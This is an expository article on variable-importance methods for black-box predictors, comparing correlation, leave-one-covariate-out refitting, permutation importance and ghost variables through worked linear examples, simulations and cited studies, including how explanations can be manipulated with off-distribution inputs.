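# Substitution-based feature importance for black-box predictors, compared with univariate relevance measures

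## What does an importance score for a black-box predictor measure?

Variable importance methods, also called feature importance methods in machine learning, score each input of a predictive model by how much it matters. People use them mostly with models such as random forests and neural networks, which often predict well but have no short list of coefficients. A black-box predictor is a fitted function f that one can run on any input without using its inner workings.

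One way to score an input is to replace its values with substitutes, rerun the predictor and measure how much the output or the error changes. Another is to train a second predictor without the input and compare the two. The oldest method does not use the predictor and measures how strongly the input is associated with the response, as a correlation coefficient does. All three scores are called "importance", but they often disagree, even with unlimited data, because they measure different things.

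Ewald, Bothmann and colleagues (2024), in *A Guide to Feature Importance Methods for Scientific Inference*, show the problem on a data set of daily bicycle rentals, with 731 observations and 12 variables such as temperature, season and humidity. A random forest with default settings explained 90% of the variance in unseen data. Shuffling each variable's values gave a different ranking of the variables than retraining the forest without each variable.

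### The statistical pieces

Y denotes the response, the quantity to predict, and X = (X1, X2, …) denotes the inputs. An analyst fits the predictor f on a training sample and evaluates it on a separate test sample, usually by squared error, the average of (Y − f(X))² over the test sample.

Correlation is a number between −1 and 1 that measures how closely two variables follow a straight line. The conditional expectation E(Y | X) is the average of Y among cases that share the same input values. No other function of the inputs predicts Y with a lower expected squared error, so regression methods are designed to estimate it. The projection of one variable onto the others is the linear combination of the others that is closest to it in squared error. The residual is the part of the variable that the others cannot reproduce linearly.

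A small linear model is enough to make the scores disagree:

Y = X1 + X2 + X3 + noise

All four terms on the right are normal with mean 0 and variance 1. X1 and the noise are independent of everything else, while X2 and X3 have a correlation of 0.95, like readings from two thermometers in the same room. The projection of X2 onto the other inputs is 0.95·X3, and the residual has variance 1 − 0.95² = 0.0975, so X3 explains about nine tenths of the variance of X2. Suppose the fit is perfect, so f(x) = x1 + x2 + x3. Its expected squared error is then 1, the variance of the noise.

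### Marginal association

Marginal association measures how strongly a variable relates to the response, ignoring the other variables. In the example, the variance of Y is 1 + 1 + 1 + 1 for the four terms plus 2 × 0.95 for the covariance between X2 and X3, or 5.9. The covariance of X1 with Y is 1, and that of X2 with Y is 1 + 0.95 = 1.95. Dividing by √5.9 gives a correlation with Y of 0.41 for X1 and 0.80 for X2 and for X3. X2 and X3 score high partly because the correlation of each with Y also includes the effect of the other.

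This takes one correlation per variable and no runs of the black box. A more flexible version fits a small model on one variable alone and measures how much it improves on a constant prediction. Burk, Ewald and colleagues (2026) include this "leave-one-covariate-in" score in *xplainfi*, a software package for importance scores, but call it rarely useful because it amounts to testing the association between two variables, for which better tools exist. By contrast, Yasenov and Adams-Cohen (2026), in *Variable Importance Recovery in Tabular Foundation Models*, recommend marginal scores for screening variables, judging how useful a cheap measurement is by itself, and finding proxies when the full set of variables is not available.

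Marginal scores miss variables that act only together. Yasenov and Adams-Cohen give an example in which Z and W are independent, Q is a noisy copy of Z with correlation ρ, and Y = ZW + noise. Knowing Z alone does not help to predict Y, because W is as likely to be negative as positive, and the same goes for W alone and for Q alone. All three marginal scores are therefore zero. But if all three variables were available, losing W would raise the squared error by 1, losing Z would raise it by 1 − ρ², and losing Q would not change it.

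### Refitting without the variable

Comparing a predictor's error with and without a variable is called leave-one-covariate-out (LOCO), or the refitting score in this text. *Distribution-Free Predictive Inference For Regression* (2016) introduced the name LOCO. The procedure splits the data in two, fits a predictor on one half, fits it again on the same half without variable j, and compares the two predictors' errors on the other half. The original proposal uses absolute error and tests whether the mean or median increase in error is above zero. In one demonstration with 200 observations and 500 variables, only five variables affected the response. The lasso, a form of linear regression that sets many coefficients to zero, kept those five and 12 irrelevant ones. The LOCO intervals for the five were well above zero, while those for the other 12 were around zero.

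For squared error, *Disentangled Feature Importance* (2025) describes LOCO as, up to scaling, a nonparametric version of R², the share of variance that a regression explains. In the linear example, the best refit without X1 is X2 + X3, which raises the error from 1 to 2. The best refit without X2 raises the coefficient of X3 from 1 to 1.95, which recovers most of X2's contribution, so the error rises only to 1.0975. *Lazy Estimation of Variable Importance for Large Neural Networks* (Gao, Stevens and colleagues, 2022) gives the general form of this increase for two inputs of variance 1: the squared coefficient times (1 − ρ²), where ρ is the correlation between the inputs. Removing X1 raises the error by 17% of the variance of Y, and removing X2 raises it by 1.7%.

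LOCO requires p + 1 fits for p variables, which is an obstacle for large models. Yasenov and Adams-Cohen tested tabular foundation models, which are pretrained networks that predict from a table of examples, and had to score only some of the variables by LOCO in their experiments with 50 variables and 200 observations. They also tuned each tree-based model once, on all the variables, and reused those settings for every refit. They warn that settings chosen for the full model may not suit a smaller one, so part of a refitting score may reflect poor tuning. Gao and colleagues reduce the computation by approximating the neural network as a linear function of its weights near their fitted values, then solving a penalised regression for the correction needed when each variable is deleted. Under their assumptions, the error of the resulting score shrinks in proportion to 1/√n, where n is the number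 of training cases.

### Substitution in a fixed predictor

Substitution keeps f fixed and changes its inputs. The crudest substitute for a variable is its mean, a method that Gao and colleagues call dropout. Replacing X2 with its mean, 0, turns the predictor into X1 + X3, which has a squared error of 2. Replacing X1 with 0 also gives an error of 2. The correlation between X2 and X3 does not affect the error, because the coefficient of X3 stays at 1 instead of adjusting to compensate for the loss of X2.

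Gao and colleagues conclude that dropout can badly overestimate importance when inputs are correlated. This conclusion depends on their goal, which is to measure how much a variable affects the response. They grant that dropout is better suited to measuring how much it affects the predictor. For example, a fixed f with a coefficient of 1 on each of its three inputs responds equally to all of them.

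Other substitutes include a shuffled copy of the variable and its ghost variable, which is its predicted value given all the others. All of them need only one fit of f, plus another run over the test sample for each variable. Random substitutes need several runs to average out random variation. Any substitute that accounts for the other variables also needs a model of each input given the rest, though this model is often much simpler than f.

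| Variable | Correlation with Y | Fall in error from a model on this variable alone | Rise in error after refitting without it (LOCO) | Rise in error with the mean in its place |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| X1 | 0.41 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| X2 | 0.80 | 3.80 | 0.10 | 1.00 |
| X3 | 0.80 | 3.80 | 0.10 | 1.00 |

Marginal association ranks X2 and X3 well above X1, but LOCO gives X1 a score about ten times theirs. Ghost variables give the same ranking as LOCO, while mean substitution and shuffling both produce a three-way tie. The table contains no estimation error, so more data would not make these measures agree.

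### Prediction change and rise in error

A score can measure how far the predictions move or how much worse they get. The prediction change is the average squared difference between the outputs before and after substitution, and computing it requires only the inputs and f. The rise in error is the increase in average squared error, and computing it also requires the true values of Y in the test sample.

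The two agree under a condition that is easy to derive. Let g be the output after the substitution, or the output of a refitted predictor. Split the new error into two parts:

Y − g = (Y − f) + (f − g)

Squaring and averaging gives

E(Y − g)² = E(Y − f)² + E(f − g)² + 2·E[(Y − f)(f − g)]

The left side is the new error, and the right side contains the old error, the prediction change and a cross term. If Y = f + noise, and the noise has mean zero and is unrelated to the inputs and to the substitute, then Y − f is that noise and the cross term is zero. The reduced predictor's error then equals the full predictor's error plus the prediction change. This holds for LOCO on X2 in the linear example, where the outputs of the two predictors differ by X2 − 0.95·X3. That difference has variance 0.0975, which equals the rise in error.

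Real predictors never satisfy the condition perfectly, since f is an estimate and its errors can depend on the inputs. In proving a related point, Ewald and colleagues use an example where the two measures differ widely. X1 and Y are independent, each with mean 0 and variance 1, and the predictor is f(x) = x1. Its mean squared error is 2. Replacing X1 with its mean of 0 lowers the error to 1, so X1 has an importance of −1 when measured by the change in error and 1 when measured by the prediction change. Both scores are correct, because the predictor relies heavily on X1 and would be more accurate without it.

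Burk and colleagues distinguish three things an importance score can describe. They are a single fitted model, the learning algorithm that would produce a somewhat different model from each new training sample, and the process that generated the data. The change in a fixed model's predictions describes that model. LOCO compares two fits, so it is more informative about the algorithm, and it approaches a measure of the data-generating process only as both fits approach the best possible predictors. Yasenov and Adams-Cohen split the error in using any score to estimate population importance into a part due to the fitted model and a part due to the finite test sample. A larger test sample shrinks only the second part.

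### Two senses of "univariate"

Critics often call importance scores univariate, a word with two meanings that are easy to confuse. A correlation with Y is univariate because its calculation uses only one input and the response. LOCO and the substitution scores use every input, since f takes them all, but they are univariate in the sense that they give one number for each variable and none for pairs or groups. Here, "univariate relevance measure" covers both kinds of score.

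Scores for single variables can miss joint importance even when the calculation uses all the variables. In the linear example, LOCO gives X2 and X3 scores of 0.0975 each, or about 0.2 in total. But if we delete both and refit, the best predictor uses only X1, and the error rises from 1 to 4.9. This increase of 3.9 is about twenty times the sum of the two scores. A relevance matrix is meant to supply the missing information by recording the joint effects of substituting pairs of variables.

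### What it means for a variable to be irrelevant

If the scores measure different things, they should also disagree about which variables deserve a zero. Raskutti, Sankaran and Ye (2026), in *Null importance*, build their account on this point. They treat "irrelevant" as a null hypothesis that one must state before choosing a method, and define several versions:

- Marginal: the variable is statistically independent of Y.
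- Conditional: the variable is independent of Y once all the other variables are known.
- Functional: the output of f does not change with the variable, whatever values the others take.
- Risk-based: within a chosen class of predictors, the lowest achievable error is the same without the variable.
- Causal: setting the variable to different values by intervention leaves the distribution of Y unchanged.

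The simplest conflict between conditional and functional irrelevance involves two identical inputs. Let X2 be an exact copy of X1, let Y = ½X1 + ½X2, and let the predictor f be the same formula. Each variable is conditionally irrelevant, because the other one already determines Y. Both are functionally relevant, because changing either one alone changes the output. For example, f(0, 0) = 0 and f(2, 0) = 1. But the input (2, 0) can never occur in the data, where the copies always match, and whether such inputs should count toward importance is a matter of definition. Yasenov and Adams-Cohen restrict their "structural" importance to combinations that can occur, so neither copy is important under their definition.

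The linear example is close to this case. As the correlation between X2 and X3 rises from 0.95 towards 1, their LOCO scores fall towards zero, while their coefficients in f remain at 1 and the mean-substitution scores do not change.

LOCO corresponds to the risk-based definition, and Raskutti and colleagues show that this makes it depend on the kind of predictor one refits. For example, if X1 is uniform between −1 and 1, X2 = X1², and Y = X2, then X1 determines Y, so X2 is conditionally irrelevant. But a linear model refitted without X2 cannot square X1, and its error rises from 0 to about 0.09. With a model flexible enough to learn the square, the LOCO score of X2 is zero.

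## What does shuffling a variable measure, and when does it mislead?

A refitting score depends on the kind of predictor the analyst trains a second time, whereas shuffling reuses the original predictor. It puts the values of one variable in random order across the test sample, leaves everything else in place and runs the predictor again. Each shuffled value is a real value of the variable, but it is assigned to a row at random and so carries no information about that row. In the running example, Y = X1 + X2 + X3 + noise with X2 and X3 correlated at 0.95, all three variables get a shuffling score of 2.

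### The procedure

Leo Breiman proposed the method in 2001 as part of the random forest, which averages the outputs of many decision trees. Each tree learns from a random resample of the training rows, and the rows left out of a tree's resample (its "out-of-bag" rows) can serve as its test sample. Breiman measured each tree's error on those rows, shuffled one variable's values among them, measured the error again and averaged the increase over the trees.

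The idea does not depend on trees. Casalicchio, Molnar and Bischl (2018), in *Visualizing the Feature Importance for Black Box Models*, set out a version for any predictor:

1. Run f on the test sample and record its average error.
2. Put the values of variable j in random order, leaving the other inputs and Y where they are.
3. Run f on the altered sample and record the new average error.
4. Subtract the old error from the new one.
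5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 with fresh random orders and average the differences.

The result is the shuffling score, better known as permutation importance. Three test rows are enough to illustrate the steps. We use the predictor f(x) = x1 + x2 + x3 and shuffle the values of X2.

| Row | x1 | x2 | x3 | Output | Shuffled x2 | New output | Squared change |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.0 | 1.0 | 1.1 | 2.1 | −1.2 | −0.1 | 4.84 |
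| B | 0.5 | −1.2 | −1.0 | −1.7 | 0.1 | −0.4 | 1.69 |
| C | −0.5 | 0.1 | 0.0 | −0.4 | 1.0 | 0.5 | 0.81 |

The prediction change for this shuffle is the average of the last column, 2.45. Three values have six possible orders, including the original, and the average change over all six is 1.63.

An analyst has to choose a loss, usually squared error for numerical responses and often accuracy, the share of correct answers, for classification. Accuracy is coarse because it can change only when a predicted class changes. If shuffling lowers a predicted probability from 0.95 to 0.70, the class stays the same and so does the accuracy.

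Importance can also be reported as either the difference between the new and old errors or their ratio. Fisher, Rudin and Dominici, who call this measure "model reliance", suggested the ratio because they considered it easier to compare across predictors. Casalicchio and colleagues point out that the ratio becomes unstable when the original error is close to zero. In the running example, the error rises from 1 to 3, so the difference is 2 and the ratio is 3. If the noise had a variance of 0.01 instead of 1, the difference would still be 2, but the ratio would be 201.

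The number of shuffles depends on how much computation is acceptable. The exact average pairs every row with every value of the variable, which takes n² runs of the predictor for n rows, or 100 million runs per variable for 10,000 rows. Ten random shuffles approximate it with 100,000 runs. The exact average also includes the n pairings of a row with its own value, which change nothing and so multiply the average by (n − 1)/n. This reduction matters with three rows but is negligible with 10,000.

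### The score in a linear model

Let β be the coefficient of a variable Z in a linear predictor, and let Z′ be the shuffled value. Shuffling changes the output by β(Z′ − Z). In a large sample Z′ has the same distribution as Z and is independent of it, so the means cancel and the variances add:

E[β²(Z − Z′)²] = β²(Var(Z) + Var(Z′)) = 2β²Var(Z)

This is the prediction change. It equals the rise in error when f fits perfectly, because the cross term by which they differ is then zero. Hooker and Mentch (2019), in *Please Stop Permuting Features: An Explanation and Alternatives*, prove that the equality also holds for a fitted least-squares model on its own training data. The model's residuals sum to zero and are uncorrelated with every input, so the cross term averages to zero over all orders. The formula also holds for the three-row table, where the variance of the x2 values is 0.816 and twice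 that is 1.63.

Shuffling Z raises the error twice as much as replacing Z by its mean. Mean substitution changes the output by β times the distance of Z from its mean, which raises the error by β²Var(Z). Both methods remove the information in Z, but shuffling also adds noise of equal size, because f still multiplies the misplaced value by β. In the running example, replacing X1 by its mean raises the error from 1 to 2, and shuffling it raises the error from 1 to 3. Refitting without X1 also gives an error of 2, so for a variable that is independent of the others, half the shuffling score equals the refitting score.

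Engineers who study computer simulations commonly use the total Sobol' index, which includes the factor of one half by definition. Mase, Owen and Seiler (2023) note in *Variable importance without impossible data* that, for independent inputs, this index is half the expected squared change in output when an independent draw replaces an input.

The linear formula extends to any additive predictor, f = s(Z) + h(the other inputs). The term h cancels, however complicated it is and however strongly its inputs correlate with Z, so the prediction change is 2Var(s(Z)). For example, if s(z) = z² and Z is normal with mean 0 and variance 1, then s(Z) has variance 2 and the score is 4, although Z and Z² are uncorrelated.

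Shuffling also detects variables that affect the outcome only through their interaction. If Y = ZW + noise, with Z and W independent and mean 0, marginal association is zero for both inputs. In the predictor f = zw, shuffling Z changes the output by W(Z′ − Z), and shuffling W changes it by Z(W′ − W), where Z′ and W′ are the shuffled values. If both variances are 1, the mean squared prediction change is 2 for each variable.

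Casalicchio and colleagues also split the score by row and plot one curve per row to show where the importance comes from. In the linear example, the expected prediction change is 1 for a row with x2 = 0 and 5 for a row with x2 = 2, since the expected squared distance from x2 to a random value is x2² + 1. A few unusual rows can therefore account for a large part of the total.

### Correlation drops out

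The shuffling score, 2β²Var(Z), depends only on a variable's own coefficient and variance. X1, X2 and X3 all have coefficient 1 and variance 1, so each scores 2. As the correlation between X2 and X3 grows, their refitting scores shrink but their shuffling scores stay at 2.

Sengupta, Maharjan and colleagues (2026) state this formally in *Reliable Explanations or Random Noise?*. They propose an index of how stable importance scores remain under harmless changes. Its redundancy axiom requires that, as one variable becomes a copy of another, merging the two should not change the explanation. They also state a proposition that the rise in error from shuffling need not vanish as the correlation approaches 1. The running example violates the axiom too. If X3 becomes an exact copy of X2, merging them leaves one variable with a coefficient of 2 and a score of 2 × 2² = 8, whereas each copy scored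 2 before.

The paper classifies permutation importance inconsistently. It cites the method as redundancy-aware because two copies of a variable get nearly equal scores, but its summary table marks the axiom as conditional or failing for permutation importance. The table is the safer guide, because a predictor may put all its weight on one copy, and the scores then need not be equal. Other methods have the same weakness. In the paper's benchmark on brain signals, movement data and electricity demand, added redundancy shifted permutation importance about as much as it shifted Integrated Gradients and DeepLIFT, two attribution methods for neural networks.

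According to Hooker, Mentch and Zhou (2021), in *Unrestricted Permutation forces Extrapolation*, whether it is a mistake to ignore correlation depends on the purpose. The squared coefficient fits the textbook reading of a linear model, in which a coefficient is the change in Y for a one-unit change in a variable with everything else held fixed. It depends on the application whether anyone needs to know what happens when one of two thermometers in a room rises by a degree and the other does not.

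A related difficulty is that correlated inputs leave the coefficients themselves poorly determined. Take the predictors

x1 + (1 + a)·x2 + (1 − a)·x3

for different values of a. Each differs from the true function by a(X2 − X3), which has a variance of only 0.1a², so for any a between −1 and 1 the squared error is at most 1.1, against a minimum of 1. Over the same range the prediction change from shuffling X2 runs from 0 to 8. Fisher, Rudin and Dominici call the range of scores among all predictors of nearly optimal accuracy "model class reliance". Where it is this wide, the shuffling score of one fitted predictor is weak evidence about how much the variable matters to the response.

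### Inputs that no training row resembles

The linear formula relies on f behaving the same way everywhere. A flexible predictor learns a function only where it has data, but shuffling evaluates it outside that region. In row A of the table above, shuffling paired x2 = −1.2 with x3 = 1.1, a combination that two thermometers in one room would hardly ever show.

In real rows of the running example, X2 − X3 has a variance of 0.1, and the two variables differ by more than 1 in about one row in 630. After shuffling, the variance is 2, and they differ by more than 1 in 48% of rows. Those rows also have the largest squared changes, so about 90% of the score (1.8 of 2) comes from combinations that barely occur in the training data. In a starker example from Hooker and colleagues, scoring pregnancy status in a model that also includes gender requires evaluating pregnant men as often as pregnant women.

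A predictor extrapolates when it runs on inputs unlike any in its training data. The score of a fitted forest can then be far from the score of the true function the forest estimates. This is separate from the fact that the score does not depend on correlation, because extrapolation remains a problem even if the analyst accepts 2β²Var(Z) as a definition of importance.

### The ten-variable experiments

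Hooker and colleagues measured the distortion with a linear model whose correct scores anyone can work out:

y = x1 + x2 + x3 + x4 + x5 + 0·x6 + 0.5·x7 + 0.8·x8 + 1.2·x9 + 1.5·x10 + noise

Every input is uniform between 0 and 1, and the noise has a standard deviation of 0.1. The inputs are independent except x1 and x2, which are linked by a Gaussian copula, a method for giving variables a chosen strength of dependence without changing their individual distributions. Each input has a variance of 1/12, so the exact shuffling score is β²/6.

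| Variables | Coefficient | Exact shuffling score | Correct rank (10 = most important) |
|---|---|---|---|
| x6 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| x7 | 0.5 | 0.04 | 2 |
| x8 | 0.8 | 0.11 | 3 |
| x1 to x5 | 1 | 0.17 | tied for 4 to 8 |
| x9 | 1.2 | 0.24 | 9 |
| x10 | 1.5 | 0.38 | 10 |

In each of 50 simulations, they generated 2,000 observations and fitted a random forest, a neural network with one layer of 20 hidden units, and an ordinary linear model. They ranked the ten variables by shuffling score, computed on the training data, and for the forests by Breiman's out-of-bag version too, then averaged the ranks across simulations.

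When x1 and x2 were independent, all three kinds of predictor ranked the variables correctly, including the five-way tie. At a correlation of 0.9, the linear models still did, but the forests and neural networks ranked x1 and x2 above x3, x4 and x5, which have the same coefficient, and often above x9, which has a larger one. The exact score of x9 is 1.44 times that of x1, so reversing their order requires inflating x1's score by at least 44% relative to x9's.

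A correlation of 0.9 is extreme, so a second design used seven correlations from 0 to 0.9 and six sample sizes from 100 to 5,000, with results averaged over 20 simulations. In this design x1 and x2 had a coefficient of 0.8, so they should rank below x3, x4 and x5 in importance. In small samples, any correlation above zero made x1 and x2 look more important than those three, and the out-of-bag scores were the worst affected. Larger samples corrected this when the correlation was weak. When it was strong, the average ranks of x1 and x2 fell as the sample grew but stayed at 5 or above, although the correct average is 4 because three variables share the coefficient 0.8 and occupy ranks 3 to 5.

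The linear models avoid the large bias because a linear fit is the same plane everywhere. Its predictions at unseen combinations of x1 and x2 follow from the coefficients it learned on the seen ones, and the score depends only on those coefficients. Hooker and colleagues conclude that the large bias requires both correlated inputs and a flexible learning method, and that the two very often occur together in practice.

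They also compared the ranks with those from methods that avoid extrapolation, either by drawing replacement values conditionally on the other variables or by refitting the predictor. On ten data sets of 200 rows, all these methods ranked the variables in the same order for forests, networks and linear models. This supports the diagnosis, because the disagreement between kinds of predictor disappeared when the methods avoided extrapolation. It does not prove that the scores from these methods are more correct, since they define importance differently and deliberately score correlated variables lower.

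### What forests and networks do outside the data

To find the mechanism, Hooker and colleagues reduced the problem to two variables. The response is y = x1 + noise, so x2 has no effect, but the two inputs have a correlation of 0.9. They trained a forest on 200 points and repeated this 100 times. The data lie in a band along the diagonal of a square, while the shuffled points fill the square. The forest's output depends only on x1 inside the band, as it should, but also varies with x2 outside it.

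A tree makes a prediction by sorting a point into a box, or leaf, and averaging the training responses there. The leaves that cover the empty corners of the square extend from the data at one end of the diagonal or the other. Suppose shuffling changes x2 from 0.1 to 0.9 in a row at (0.1, 0.1). The correct output is 0.1 at both points. Some trees reach the new point through a split on x1 and predict about 0.1, but others reach it through a split on x2, which served as a stand-in for x1 during training, and average the rows near (0.9, 0.9). If a third of the trees split on x2 in this way, the forest's output rises to about 0.37, and x2 appears important even though changing it did not change the correct output.

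This explains the score of an irrelevant variable, but not fully why the scores of x1 and x2 both rise when both have real effects, as in the ten-variable model. For that model, Hooker and colleagues add that data concentrated along the diagonal strengthen the pair's combined signal, so trees split on x1 or x2 more often.

Neural networks fail in a different way. When the same researchers trained 100 networks on the two-variable data, the networks' predictions agreed near the data but diverged away from it. An individual network can be far from the true value in a corner with no data, and any such error adds to the measured importance. The researchers suspect that the cause is similar to that of the oscillations of high-degree polynomials beyond the range of the points they fit.

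The distortion matters when analysts use the scores to choose variables. A common procedure is to fit a forest, drop the least important variable, and repeat. If the scores are inflated, this can keep two correlated variables and drop stronger ones. In hourly bicycle-rental data with 14 inputs, a forest's default out-of-bag score ranked temperature high, but temperature ranked as quite unimportant when the researchers retrained the forest after shuffling each variable. They warn that screening by the default score might have led an analyst to keep temperature instead of year, which could have harmed the later analysis.

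### When no single shuffle hurts

Correlation can also push the scores down. *Permutation Importance with Multicollinear or Correlated Features*, a worked example from the machine-learning library scikit-learn, trains a forest of 100 trees to classify breast tumours from a set of strongly correlated measurements. The forest classifies 97% of the test cases correctly. On the training data, shuffling any one measurement lowers accuracy by at most 0.012, averaged over ten shuffles. On the test data, the changes look like chance. Taken one at a time, the scores suggest that no measurement matters, even though the forest predicts accurately from the full set.

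The forest spreads its splits over many measurements that carry much the same information. Shuffling one of them disturbs only the trees that use it heavily, and the rest still predict correctly. Similarly, if a signal of variance 1 reaches a linear predictor through k identical copies, each with a coefficient of 1/k, each copy has a shuffling score of 2/k². With ten copies, each scores 0.02, for a total of 0.2. Shuffling all ten together, so that each row receives another row's whole set, gives a score of 2.

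scikit-learn's remedy is to group the measurements by their rank correlations, pick a cut-off by eye and keep one measurement from each group. A new forest on the reduced set again reaches 97%, so the discarded columns were redundant for prediction. The remedy does require a new predictor, and the new scores describe that predictor rather than the original.

An alternative is to keep the predictor and shuffle the whole group together. *Feature redundancy, redshift, and class-prior effects in SDSS--WISE photometric classification* (2026) did this for a classifier of astronomical objects. Three measures of an object's apparent size scored 0.0001, 0.0001 and 0.0005 when shuffled singly, a total of 0.0007, but 0.0021 when shuffled together. The group score still depends on which other variables the predictor can use. Redshift, the stretching of an object's light towards red, accounted for 80%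 of the total importance, and in a classifier without redshift the size group scored 0.1422, about 68 times as much.

These cases do not contradict the ten-variable experiments, because the scores are judged against different references. The forests overstated x1 and x2 relative to what shuffling would give for the true function, while the tumour and astronomy scores understate each variable relative to what its group contributes. Both errors can occur in one predictor. Hooker and colleagues note that the joint score cannot be worked out from single-variable scores, as in the running example, where X2 and X3 score 2 each but shuffling them as a pair gives 2 × 3.9 = 7.8.

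### Impossible inputs and manipulation

Some shuffled rows are impossible, not just rare. Mase and colleagues give examples such as people who graduated from high school before they were born, patients whose systolic blood pressure is below their diastolic pressure, and residents of both Idaho and Los Angeles County. No one can check a predictor's output for such a person, because there is no correct answer. Mase and colleagues argue that users cannot trust an explanation based on these outputs.

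Slack and colleagues showed in 2020 that an algorithm can make unfair predictions for every real person and still look fair to LIME and SHAP, two popular explanation methods that build synthetic inputs by mixing values from different rows. The algorithm does this by making fair predictions only on the synthetic inputs.

The same trick works on shuffling. The predictor f = x1 + x2 + x3 from the running example can be changed to output x1 + 2·x3 whenever x2 and x3 differ by more than 1. This alters about one real prediction in 630. But it applies to nearly half of the shuffled rows, where the output no longer depends on x2, so the prediction change from shuffling X2 falls from 2 to about 0.25. Someone could hide the use of a variable this way with almost no loss of accuracy, provided that another input is a close proxy for it.

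As a remedy, Mase and colleagues favour Cohort Shapley, which explains the prediction for one target row using only observed rows. It starts with the average prediction over all rows, then keeps only the rows similar to the target on one variable, then those also similar on a second, and so on. The method credits each variable with the resulting change in the average, and averages this credit over all possible orders of adding the variables. This average is the variable's Shapley value, a concept from cooperative game theory.

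In one of their examples, the predictor is x1 − 2·x2, there are three inputs that are each 0 or 1, and the target row has all three at 0. The average prediction over the eight possible rows is −0.5. Keeping only the rows with x1 = 0 changes the average to −1, and keeping only those that also have x2 = 0 changes it to 0, which is the prediction for the target row. Averaged over all orders of fixing the inputs, the contributions are −0.5 for x1, 1 for x2 and 0 for x3.

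They then suppose that the combination (1, 1, 0) is impossible and take a predictor that outputs 1 there and 0 everywhere else. Every real prediction is 0, so Cohort Shapley gives all three variables a score of zero. Shuffling x3 gives it a positive score, because it can turn the real row (1, 1, 1) into the impossible one. If the seven possible rows are equally common, this happens to (1, 1, 1) with probability 3/7, and the average prediction change across all rows is 3/49, or about 0.06.

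The method also has drawbacks. Someone must decide what counts as similar for each variable, which is hard for continuous ones. A variable that the predictor never uses can receive credit through its association with others. For example, with (1, 1, 0) removed, x3 gets 0.03 in the first predictor, which ignores it. Mase and colleagues want this property for auditing fairness, where a protected trait such as race may act through other variables, but it would mislead a developer trying to find out which inputs the predictor uses. Two strongly related variables can also share their importance until both seem unimportant, as with the tumour data.

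For questions about accuracy, they accept shuffling only as a "one way diagnostic". If accuracy barely drops, the variable probably plays only a small part in the predictions. If it drops a lot, the variable may be important or the model may be extrapolating poorly. The tumour example shows that even a low score for one variable is no reason to discard its whole group.

### The case for shuffling

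Much of the criticism concerns using shuffling to draw conclusions about the world rather than about the model. Hooker and colleagues say they want a score that estimates a property of the true response function, and they set aside the "model audit", in which the fitted predictor is the object of interest. An auditor who asks whether a lending model uses an applicant's postcode is studying only the model, and already has it. As Mase and colleagues observe, the fitted predictor f is in the computer, so the auditor can directly compute how any change in input affects its output.

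Shuffling can show whether f uses a variable. If f ignores the variable, the prediction change is exactly zero, whatever the correlations, which association and refitting don't guarantee. For example, the predictor x1 + 2·x3 gives X2 a prediction change of 0, although X2 has a correlation of 0.80 with Y. Any prediction change above zero proves that f responds to the variable somewhere. When two inputs are exact copies and f = ½x1 + ½x2, shuffling gives each of them 0.5, while refitting gives both zero even though f uses both.

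The auditor should use the prediction change here, not the rise in error. If the predictor is f(x) = x1 and the response Y is unrelated to X1, shuffling X1 gives a prediction change of 2 but no rise in error, because the shuffled values are as useless for predicting Y as the real ones.

Extrapolation does not invalidate this use, since an odd output at an unlikely input is still part of f's behavior. It does affect the size of the score, which averages over unlikely inputs as if they were common. Sometimes an engineer needs that average. If one of the two thermometers in the running example breaks and starts reporting plausible readings unrelated to the room, the squared error of f rises from 1 to 3, which is the increase that the shuffling score gives.

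## What does replacing a variable by its prediction from the others measure?

Shuffling a variable replaces its value in each row without regard to the other inputs, so one thermometer can be given a value of −1.2 while another in the same room has 1.1. Delicado and Peña (2019), in *Understanding complex predictive models with Ghost Variables*, propose replacing an input Z with its ghost variable, E(Z | X), where X stands for all the other inputs. This is the average value of Z among cases with the same X.

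In the running example, Y = X1 + X2 + X3 + noise with X2 and X3 correlated at 0.95, the ghost of X2 (its prediction from the other inputs) is 0.95·X3, and the ghost of X3 is 0.95·X2. The other two inputs carry no information about X1, so its ghost is its mean, 0. The ghost score, the change in prediction when the ghost replaces the variable, is 1 for X1 and 0.0975 for each of X2 and X3. Refitting the predictor without each variable gives the same three numbers but needs three more fits. This match depends on the shape of f and fails for some very simple predictors.

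### The procedure

1. Fit the predictor f on the training sample with all the inputs.
2. In the test sample, regress Z on the other inputs. The regression can be linear, additive (a sum of smooth curves, one per input) or, with many inputs, a lasso.
3. Replace the real value of Z in each row by the fitted value from that regression, and leave the other inputs alone.
4. Run f on the altered rows and average the squared difference from the original outputs.
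5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 for every other variable.

The method does not use the response Y after step 1, so the ghost variable contains no information about Y beyond what the other inputs contain. Delicado and Peña run the regression in step 2 on the test sample so that the training sample affects the scores only through f. Someone who has a trained predictor and a separate set of cases can therefore compute the scores without the training data.

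The three rows that illustrated shuffling also work here, with f(x) = x1 + x2 + x3 and 0.95·x3 as the ghost of x2.

| Row | x1 | x2 | x3 | Output | Ghost of x2 | New output | Squared change |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.0 | 1.0 | 1.1 | 2.1 | 1.045 | 2.145 | 0.002 |
| B | 0.5 | −1.2 | −1.0 | −1.7 | −0.95 | −1.45 | 0.063 |
| C | −0.5 | 0.1 | 0.0 | −0.4 | 0.00 | −0.5 | 0.010 |

The average squared change is 0.025, compared with 1.63 for shuffling. The ghost of X2 differs from X3 by only 0.05·X3, so the altered rows lie along the middle of the band of real data. As a result, f does not have to extrapolate.

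Delicado and Peña's 2023 journal version, *Understanding complex predictive models with ghost variables*, divides the score by the predictor's mean squared error on the test sample. This makes scores comparable across responses measured in different units, but it also makes them depend on the noise variance. In the running example the error is 1, so the division changes nothing. If the noise variance were 0.01, the scaled score of X2 would be 9.75, while the unscaled score would still be 0.0975. The scores below are unscaled unless noted otherwise.

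### Why it matches refitting in a linear model

Write the predictor as f = h(X) + βZ, where h contains everything that does not involve Z. Putting in the ghost changes the output by β(Z − E(Z | X)), and the average square of that is

ghost score = β² · E[Var(Z | X)]

Var(Z | X) is the variance that Z still has among cases with the same X. The corresponding formula for shuffling was 2β²Var(Z). The factor of 2 disappears because the ghost variable adds no random noise, and only the variance that the other inputs cannot predict remains.

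Now suppose an analyst deletes Z and refits. With unlimited data, the best predictor that uses only X is the average of f among cases with the same X, which is h(X) + βE(Z | X). Replacing Z by its ghost in f gives the same function. In the running example, replacing X2 by its ghost, 0.95·X3, gives X1 + 1.95·X3, which is also the result of refitting without X2.

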